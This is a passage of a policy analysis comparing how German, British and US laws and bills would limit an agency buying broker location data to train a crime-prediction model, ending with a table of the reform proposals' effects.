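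Critics first object that training uses the data for a new purpose. A burglary victim, for example, gives police a statement to help them catch the burglar. Under the Law Enforcement Directive, police may reuse it for another police purpose if a law authorises this and the reuse is necessary and proportionate. Botta's statement on the Berlin reform, *Gesetz zur Reform des Berliner Polizei- und Ordnungsrechts*, examines the training power against this rule. The Weizenbaum-Institut, a research institute on digital society, also called for changes to the draft concerning proportionality, clarity, purpose limitation and transparency.

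GFF (2026), a German civil liberties organisation, raises the second objection, warning that the federal proposals would let police send their data to private companies for AI training. It also finds that the draft on data analysis has no rules to protect highly sensitive police data from leaks, misuse or manipulation. Baden-Württemberg's data protection commissioner focused on the analysis power in that state's bill, which he regarded as a considerable interference with fundamental rights (LfDI Baden-Württemberg, 2025).

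Supporters can argue that police software works badly when trained on unrealistic data. A speech-recognition tool trained without real emergency calls will make more mistakes when someone needs help. That is a good argument for some training, but not for a power that also covers models that score individuals.

The training powers probably wouldn't authorise the example purchase, because they help police who already hold data lawfully. The German parliament's researchers found no suitable power for the federal police to buy data from brokers. The Constitutional Court has Hesse's revised law before it and may soon say more about external data. The Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, addresses both external data and AI training in its submission, *Stellungnahme des Chaos Computer Clubs an das Bundesverfassungsgericht zur automatisierten Datenanalyse* (Kurz, Leibfarth and Marx,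 2026).

### Britain's lighter regime for bulk data

Britain's intelligence agencies need a warrant under Part 7 of the Investigatory Powers Act to keep a bulk personal dataset. A minister must decide to issue the warrant, and a judicial commissioner, usually a senior judge, must approve it. In 2023 the agencies told David Anderson, a barrister and member of the House of Lords reviewing the Act at the government's request, that this process was too slow for public and harmless data.

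Training was one of the agencies' main reasons. *Independent Review of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016* (Anderson, 2023) explains that a model needs large amounts of data resembling the material it will process in use, and that developers need to swap datasets by trial and error. Commercial partners could do this freely with common public datasets, while MI5 took a median of more than three months to obtain a new warrant. The agencies added that the delays frustrated data scientists, who are hard to recruit. Most of their examples were tools for sorting material. GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, had trained a model that searches documents in English and a foreign language at once, and MI5 was working on software that detects firearms in photographs.

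Anderson recommended lighter rules for data in which people have little or no expectation of privacy, such as news articles, academic papers and company registers. He supported this only if a judicial commissioner approved each dataset or class of datasets. MI5 and MI6 estimated that about 20% of their datasets would qualify, and GCHQ estimated about 8%. The campaign groups Liberty and Privacy International opposed any loosening.

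Parliament created the lighter regime as Part 7A through the *Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Act 2024*, in force since October 2024. The head of an agency, or an official acting for them, can authorise a dataset for 12 months if the people in it "could have no, or only a low, reasonable expectation of privacy". A judicial commissioner must normally approve the decision first, but reviews only whether the dataset meets this test. The agency judges necessity and proportionality itself. Once a commissioner has approved a category of datasets, the agency can add new ones to it without asking again.

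Section 226A lists five factors to consider along with all the other circumstances. Bought location data does badly on each of them.

| Factor | The file in the example purchase |
|---|---|
| Nature of the data | Movements over 90 days, including nights at home and visits to clinics |
| Whether people made it public or agreed to publication | They let apps use their location and didn't agree to publication |
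| Editorial or professional standards, if published | None |
| How widely people know about it, if public | Few phone owners know that the trade exists |
| Use already made of it in the public domain | Advertisers use similar data, but under private contracts |

The agencies' best argument comes from the government's code of practice, *Bulk personal datasets* (2025). Under the code, it is relevant that datasets about citizens are available on public forums in some countries, free or for a payment. Data that wouldn't normally qualify may also do so if an agency will use it only for "capability development", which includes building and testing machine learning models. An agency can also define a whole category of datasets by that use, and then doesn't need prior judicial approval for each new training set.

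Anderson had noticed the same argument in 2023, writing in a footnote that use for training might point towards lighter oversight, but he took it no further because the agencies didn't press it. The argument is now part of the code. It has some merit because an analyst can train a model on a file without looking at anyone in it. But phone owners don't know what an agency plans to do with their data, so its plans can hardly reduce the privacy they expect. The statute's test depends on the nature of the dataset, which gives a challenger a good argument that the code goes too far.

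The example purchase should fail even with the code's help. According to the code, a Part 7A dataset is highly unlikely to contain particularly sensitive information, such as a substantial proportion of sensitive personal data, and this file shows where a million people worship and see doctors. The agency also wants to use the data to score people, not only to develop a capability. A better candidate would be a foreign location file already circulating online that an agency wants only for training software to fill gaps in phone tracks.

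If an agency did get a training authorisation, the limits on how it could then use the model would be weak. The code bars the agency from using a dataset held for capability development for any other purpose without separate authorisation. But a trained model isn't the dataset, and an anonymous model contains no personal data, so this rule doesn't clearly stop the agency from using the model in an investigation. The agency would still need authority to hold the new location data required for scoring, which for bulk data of this kind would mean a Part 7 warrant.

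Privacy International's *PI response to Home Office consultation on codes of practice* argues that the whole "low privacy" category conflicts with established privacy principles and lacks safeguards that the European Convention on Human Rights requires. These warrant rules do not apply to the police, who process data under general data protection law. Britain also has no equivalent of the EU's ban on predicting crime from a profile.

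### Whether to regulate training or the finished system

The German training powers and the British warrants regulate what an agency does with data before it has a working model, while the AI Act's strictest rule applies only once someone puts a system on the market or into use.

One argument for requiring express authority to train is that a rule about scores does little for most people in the training set. Nearly all of the million owners will never be flagged, but the agency has still gathered and processed 90 days of data about them. Another is that requiring the agency to ask first gives a parliament or judge a chance to refuse. After training, the agency can delete the file and argue that the remaining 51 numbers are anonymous.

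A legislature can grant authority as easily as withhold it. Police in Berlin gained a power by statute, and whether that statute protects anyone depends on its conditions. Authorisation also takes time, three months in MI5's case, and the delay is the same for a firearm detector and a crime predictor unless the law distinguishes between them. A rule about training doesn't affect an agency that buys a finished model from a vendor.

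Regulating the system avoids that last problem. The AI Act's ban applies to a police force whether it trained the crime model itself, hired a contractor or bought the software ready-made. The ban also covers the stage at which officers can visit someone because of a score, without restricting harmless training. Its weakness is the national security exclusion, which exempts the intelligence service entirely. For the intelligence service, a warrant requirement like Britain's, which applies when the agency decides to keep the file, is more useful.

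## Proposed reforms and what each would stop

British intelligence agencies need a warrant to keep a file like the one in the example purchase. American reformers have focused on stopping agencies from buying such files. But an agency barred from buying them might still train a model on a file it already bought, buy a finished model, or pay a vendor for scores. How far a bill would limit behavioural prediction depends on how it deals with those alternatives, and none of the purchase bans below mentions training.

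### The 2024 House bill

Most current proposals descend from the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which a bipartisan group including Senator Ron Wyden and Representatives Zoe Lofgren and Warren Davidson introduced in 2021. The House passed it 219–199 in April 2024, as Bowman and Dwyer note, but the Senate never voted on it and it lapsed when that Congress ended. The 212–212 defeat they also mention from that year was of a different proposal, which would have required a warrant to search Americans' messages in data collected under Section 702, the foreign-surveillance power at issue in the Hasbajrami case.

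The bill would have amended the Stored Communications Act, which stops a phone company from volunteering customer records to the police but lets it sell them to a broker. The bill would have barred police and intelligence agencies from paying for records that a third party had collected from the device or online account of anyone in the United States or any American abroad, no matter how many brokers had handled the records. It would also have barred agencies from sharing such records with one another or using them in court.

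This ban covers the example purchase because the woman's 7.42 point came from her phone. The bill would have stopped the FBI, ICE, the NSA or a county sheriff from buying it. No later federal bill covers as many buyers.

The bill was much weaker against the alternatives. It banned obtaining records, so an agency that had bought the 9 billion points before the law took effect could have kept them and trained on them. An agency could also have bought a finished model, because its 51 numbers aren't a record about anyone. The bill might have covered scores, since it applied to "other information" about a person as well as records, but a vendor could have argued that it had calculated the score and hadn't collected it from anyone's phone.

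### The 2026 bill and federal police

The fullest current proposal is the *Government Surveillance Reform Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which Davidson, an Ohio Republican, introduced in March with three Democrats. It would renew Section 702 until April 2030 in return for many restrictions. Title II, which keeps the older bill's name, would bar federal law-enforcement agencies from obtaining personal data from private organisations "in exchange for anything of value".

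The proposal's drafters anticipated most of the agencies' arguments. Personal data includes anything "reasonably linkable" to a person or a household's device, even anonymised data that someone could link by adding other data, so ICE's argument about advertising identifiers would fail. Access and licensing fees count as payment, so the ban covers searches on Locate X or CLEAR as well as delivered files. An exception covers data that people voluntarily made public, but every seller in the chain must attest under penalty of perjury that they did so, and the exception never applies to location or biometric data.

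The ban extends to data "derived from" other personal data, so the FBI couldn't pay a vendor to score the million phone owners, just as it couldn't buy their movements. It could still buy the model, because the model's 51 numbers aren't linkable to anyone. The FBI could then run the model on movements it had gathered lawfully, for example with its own licence-plate cameras, if the model suited that kind of data.

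**Files already held.** Title II doesn't order agencies to delete data bought before it takes effect, though the attorney general would have to write procedures that minimise retention. Federal officers could search personal data for records about particular people only if those people consented, their safety was threatened, or the agency had a court order that would let it demand the same data. Read literally, this rule covers old files as well as new ones.

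If ICE already owned a file, the bill would restrict matching charged people to their phones and looking up finished scores, because both are queries about particular people. It wouldn't restrict adjusting the model's weights, which isn't such a query. An agency could therefore train freely if it got its labels without matching people to phones, such as by predicting visits to a place instead of criminal charges.

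**Mixed files.** The bill would let an agency buy protected people's data as part of a larger compilation if the agency can't reasonably separate it from data about people the bill doesn't protect. This exception wouldn't cover the example purchase if all million phones were in the United States. It might cover a worldwide file, because a broker can easily remove coordinates inside the United States but can't easily tell which phones in Paris belong to American tourists. The agency would have to delete the protected data it found before any "operational use" of the file. Because the bill doesn't define that phrase, an agency might argue that training an experimental model comes before operational use. Adding a sentence to the bill stating that training counts as operational use would remove that argument.

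**Data from other agencies.** Federal police couldn't accept data that another government body had bought in a way forbidden to the police. If they discovered that they had done so, they would have to destroy the data and stop using "any information derived from" it. A model's weights are information derived from its training data, so on a plain reading they would have to stop using the model too, although they would have to destroy only the data. This is the closest the bill comes to the deletion orders the FTC has imposed on companies. The rule wouldn't cover foreign partners, because the statute the bill amends defines a governmental entity as a federal, state or local body. An allied intelligence service could therefore buy the data and give it to the FBI free of charge.

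The bill also bars agencies from using unlawfully bought data, or evidence derived from it, in any investigation or trial. People could probably sue as well, because the ban would become part of the Stored Communications Act, which already lets them claim at least $10,000 from the government for a wilful violation. But they would first have to find out that their phone was in the purchased data.

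### Intelligence agencies and local police

Section 404 of the same bill covers intelligence agencies separately and is stricter in one respect. They couldn't "acquire" a dataset containing protected data even without paying, so the rule would cover a broker's free sample. The exceptions include court orders, consent, emergencies that threaten life, and datasets from which an agency can't reasonably separate the protected data beforehand. The last exception would cover the Defense Intelligence Agency's mixed location data, but the agency would have to delete the American data, which it now keeps in a separate database, before using the rest.

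Section 406 would also limit how long the agencies could keep data they acquired for foreign intelligence purposes outside the surveillance statute. They would have five years from collection to destroy unevaluated information that might concern protected people, with exceptions for litigation and some investigations. This would apply to some files agencies already hold, but five years is ample time to train a model.

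The 2026 bill is weaker than the 2024 bill on state and local police, who would only have to publish information about their purchases. A sheriff who made the example purchase would have to report each year what the data cost, that it included locations, and that it covered about a million people. The sheriff could then train the model and send deputies to the homes of people it flagged, as Pasco County's sheriff did with a cruder system.

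### A spending ban and Montana's law

In May 2026 the House Appropriations Committee adopted a narrower measure by Representative Adriano Espaillat, a New York Democrat. His office's *Espaillat, Lofgren, and Wyden Lead Congressional Efforts to Close Data Broker Loophole* (2026) describes a ban on using taxpayers' money to buy the personal data of people living or travelling in the United States. The ban applies to the FBI, the Drug Enforcement Administration, the Marshals Service and the firearms bureau ATF.

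The funding ban would cover four agencies, all in the Justice Department. It would leave out the NSA, as well as ICE, Customs and Border Protection and the Secret Service, whose inspector general criticised their purchases in 2023. Because the ban restricts only spending, it wouldn't stop an agency from accepting a free trial or training on a file it already had. Congress would also have to renew it with each year's budget.

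A committee's vote has no legal force unless the clause is included in an enacted spending law. That was doubtful in late 2026, when Congress was still discussing a stopgap bill to fund the government, according to Guariglia's *Mass Surveillance Is Too Important to Shove into Must-Pass Bill* (2026). Stopgap bills normally keep the previous year's conditions, so a new restriction wouldn't apply under one.

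In 2025 Montana became the first state to pass a version of the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, as Bowman and Dwyer note. The law, SB 282, bars government bodies in the state from paying for several kinds of data, including precise location data and pseudonymous data. The pseudonymous category would cover phone records tied to an advertising identifier. Police can still get the data with a warrant, the owner's consent or an investigative subpoena, which a Montana judge issues at a prosecutor's request.

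A Montana sheriff therefore couldn't make the example purchase. ICE could still buy the same data, because a state can't control what federal agencies buy. The law doesn't address training or finished models, and it covers a vendor's score only if a court treats the score as one of the listed kinds of data.

In 2025, other states considered bills on the privacy of records they hold, such as benefits and tax files. Bowman and Dwyer count 79 such bills in 29 states, 17 of them enacted. Some of the bills strengthened protection and others weakened it, but rules on who may see a state's benefits records do not cover location data held by brokers.

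### Why the timing depends on Section 702

Supporters of a purchase ban have repeatedly tried to attach it to the renewal of Section 702, a surveillance power that many members of Congress consider essential. In April 2026, shortly before it was due to expire, the Office of Rep. Warren Davidson (2026) announced an amendment to the renewal bill that would have barred the federal government from buying Americans' data from brokers. Congress put off the deadline without enacting the ban.

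In June the renewal failed, and Section 702 lapsed on the 12th. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Democratic support collapsed after President Trump chose Bill Pulte, a mortgage official loyal to him, to lead the intelligence agencies temporarily. Collection continues because the surveillance court approved a year's programme in March, which the Brennan Center calculates will last until 17 March 2027.

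Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, which changed the bargaining over renewing Section 702. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reports a plan to put the renewal into the annual defence bill before the old Congress leaves. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, supports renewing this year and expects "a very different 702" if the new Congress writes it. Wyden wants reforms first. On 12 November more than 25 groups asked Congress to keep the renewal out of the defence bill and to close the data broker loophole, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), an overview by the anoni.net community. The outcome was still open when the overview was published on 4 December.

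If Congress passes the renewal in the defence bill without reforms, supporters of a purchase ban will lose their best chance to enact one. Either way, if the Government Surveillance Reform Act has not passed by 3 January 2027, it will lapse with the old Congress and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### The case against a ban

Officials who oppose a purchase ban argue first that they would lose investigations. Their best public example is the drug tunnel in San Luis, Arizona. ICE had no suspect when it noticed the phones there, so it is hard to see what evidence agents could have shown a judge beforehand. A ban would probably have kept them from getting that lead.

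Other evidence is much less favourable to the agencies. The IRS found no suspects with the data, and the three agencies the inspector general audited kept no consistent record of its use, so they can't show how many cases depended on it. When police are investigating a crime at a known location, they can serve a warrant on the broker, as they did on Google, and Title II lets them reimburse a company for the cost of complying.

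A better objection to the 2026 text is that Title II has no emergency exception for buying data. It has one for querying data, and the rule for intelligence agencies has one for acquiring data. Police looking for a kidnapped child could ask a broker to give them the data free, since the ban covers only exchanges for value, but they would depend on the broker's goodwill. A short exception that required a report to a court afterwards would solve this.

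The bill also covers much more than location data. A federal agent who pays for an address lookup to find a witness would be buying personal data, and the exception for government records wouldn't cover an address that came from a credit file. The agent would need a subpoena for an address that the witness's neighbours already know. A ban limited to location, browsing and similar records would avoid that problem, but agencies could still buy the address tables that link phones to names.

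The Biden administration also opposed the 2024 bill because foreign governments and private companies could keep buying the same data, so Americans would gain little privacy while their own agencies lost a tool. Congress and the Justice Department have since restricted sales to China, Russia and a few other countries, which weakens the point about foreign governments. Private companies can still buy the data, but they have less power over the people it describes. A shoe company that buys a record of a person's movements can send her advertisements, while the police can stop her car or search her house. That difference is why the Fourth Amendment has always restricted the government more than private companies.

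**The workload of a warrant requirement.** The three Homeland Security agencies ran at least 71,000 queries in two years, about 97 a day. If each query had needed its own warrant, and each warrant had taken three hours to prepare, the agencies would have needed about 53 full-time staff to prepare them. The actual workload would be smaller because one warrant can cover the dozens of queries that an investigation may produce.

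Stricter approval can also reduce the number of searches. The FBI's searches for Americans in Section 702 data fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024 as the bureau tightened its procedures, which Congress wrote into law in 2024. Searches rose to 7,413 in 2025. Those figures don't show whether the searches that stopped would have been useful. Some searches should stop, though, such as the CBP employee's tracking of coworkers, for which no judge would have signed a warrant.

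A warrant requirement would end the kind of training in the example purchase, because the government could not show probable cause against a million people. The argument about cost therefore hardly matters here. On present evidence, officials would lose little, because no agency has shown that such a model works. Even the accurate model imagined earlier was wrong about more than 99% of the people it flagged for a rare offence.

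### Reporting by the police

Disclosure rules are easier to pass than bans because they don't take anything away from an agency. Sherman's proposed reporting duty for federal law enforcement would let the public learn of the example purchase and perhaps its purpose.

Whether a disclosure rule revealed a model trained on purchased data would depend on what agencies had to report. The Data Mining Reporting Act already requires annual reports on predictive models, and agencies have reported little under it. A useful rule would require each agency to state separately whether it had trained a model on purchased data, what the model predicts and whether anyone uses its scores. Agencies should also report the number of people in the data, not just the number of queries.

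Congress has also considered closer supervision of the intelligence agencies. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025), as its intelligence committee reported it that November, contained sections on audits of spending on commercial data, quarterly briefings and purging "incidentally collected" information about Americans. The purging section would do little for the million phone owners, because an agency that orders a file of American phones hasn't collected their data incidentally.

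### Limits on what brokers may sell

A ban on selling the data applies to every buyer, so it answers the objection about foreign states and private companies. The Health and Location Data Protection Act, which Senator Elizabeth Warren introduced in 2022, would have barred brokers from selling location and health data to anyone, with narrow exceptions. Congress didn't pass it. The bill would have stopped the FBI, a sheriff or a shoe company from buying the data, but a broker could still have sold a model it had trained on that data.

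Some states have adopted parts of this idea. Maryland's privacy law prohibits the sale of sensitive data, including precise location, and Oregon has banned the sale of data that locates someone to within about 1,750 feet. A broker would have to remove the records of phones from those states before delivering the example file, and the agency could train on the rest.

California's Delete Act lets a resident make a single deletion request that goes to every registered broker, and brokers had to start acting on these requests in August 2026. But the Act defines a broker as a business without a direct relationship with the consumer, as Bowman and Dwyer note. The weather app has such a relationship, so it isn't a broker and can go on collecting new points. The woman also has to know that the service exists before it can help her.

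The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau came closest to a national rule, with a proposal it withdrew in May 2025. The proposal would have covered the names and addresses in credit files and treated more data brokers as credit reporting agencies, including firms that sell people's income or credit history, regardless of how the buyer planned to use the information. The bureau said such rules weren't necessary or appropriate at the time.

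The rule would have made the example purchase harder but would not have prevented it. A location file bought to predict crime isn't income or credit data, so the broker could probably still have sold it. The agency would have had more trouble buying address tables to match phones to people, but it could still have obtained names and addresses directly from credit bureaus.

### Rules on training and prediction

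Few American proposals address training itself, and some of them protect the government rather than the people in the data. Section 408 of the House intelligence bill, for instance, concerns common policies on using classified data to train AI. Such policies make sense for an agency worried about a model leaking secrets, but they wouldn't apply to purchased location data, which isn't classified.

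A 2024 Senate bill, the PREPARED for AI Act, came closer to stopping the crime model. Senators Gary Peters and Thom Tillis proposed rules for federal agencies' purchase and use of AI, including a ban on some systems that rate people's trustworthiness or social standing from their behaviour. An agency could have argued that its model estimates the chance of one offence and does not rate anyone's general character. A Senate committee approved the bill, but it expired at the end of that Congress. The EU's ban on predicting crime solely from a profile is harder to avoid because it covers the prediction itself.

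Congresswoman Trahan's proposed rewrite of the Privacy Act could also restrict training. If the new Act covered any processing of personal records, not just retrieval by name or identifier, an agency would have to publish a notice and show that the data is relevant before training a model on it. Law-enforcement exemptions could undo much of this.

Congress could also extend a purchase ban to cover training with a few lines of text. It could define "use" to include training, forbid training on data that agencies bought before the ban, and require agencies to stop using any model built on unlawfully obtained data. Opponents could fairly object that such a rule would also restrict harmless tools, such as software that corrects bad coordinates, unless it exempted models that don't score people.

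The table sets out what each proposal would do to the example purchase and its alternatives.

| Proposal | Who couldn't buy the file | File already held | Training | Buying a finished model | Buying scores | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act (2024) | Federal, state and local police; intelligence agencies | Agency keeps it | No rule | Allowed | Unclear | Passed the House, then lapsed |
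| Government Surveillance Reform Act, Title II | Federal police | Limits on looking people up | No direct rule | Allowed | Banned | Not enacted; lapses on 3 January 2027 |
| Same bill, sections 404 and 406 | Intelligence agencies | Five-year limit on much unevaluated data | No direct rule | Allowed | Banned | Not enacted; lapses on 3 January 2027 |
| Espaillat spending ban | FBI, DEA, Marshals, ATF | Agency keeps it | No rule | Probably allowed | Depends on how the text defines personal data | Adopted in committee, May 2026 |
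| Montana's SB 282 | State and local bodies in Montana | Agency keeps it | No rule | Probably allowed | Unclear | Law |
| Disclosure by federal police | Nobody | Possibly a report | Possibly a report | Possibly a report | Possibly a report | Sherman's proposal |
| Health and Location Data Protection Act | Any buyer | Agency keeps it | No rule | Allowed | Probably allowed | Not enacted |
| Maryland and Oregon bans on sales | Any buyer, for data those laws cover | Agency keeps it | No rule | Probably allowed | Unclear | Law |
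| Consumer finance rule | Probably nobody, but tighter limits on address data | Agency keeps it | No rule | Allowed | Limited for credit and similar decisions | Withdrawn May 2025 |
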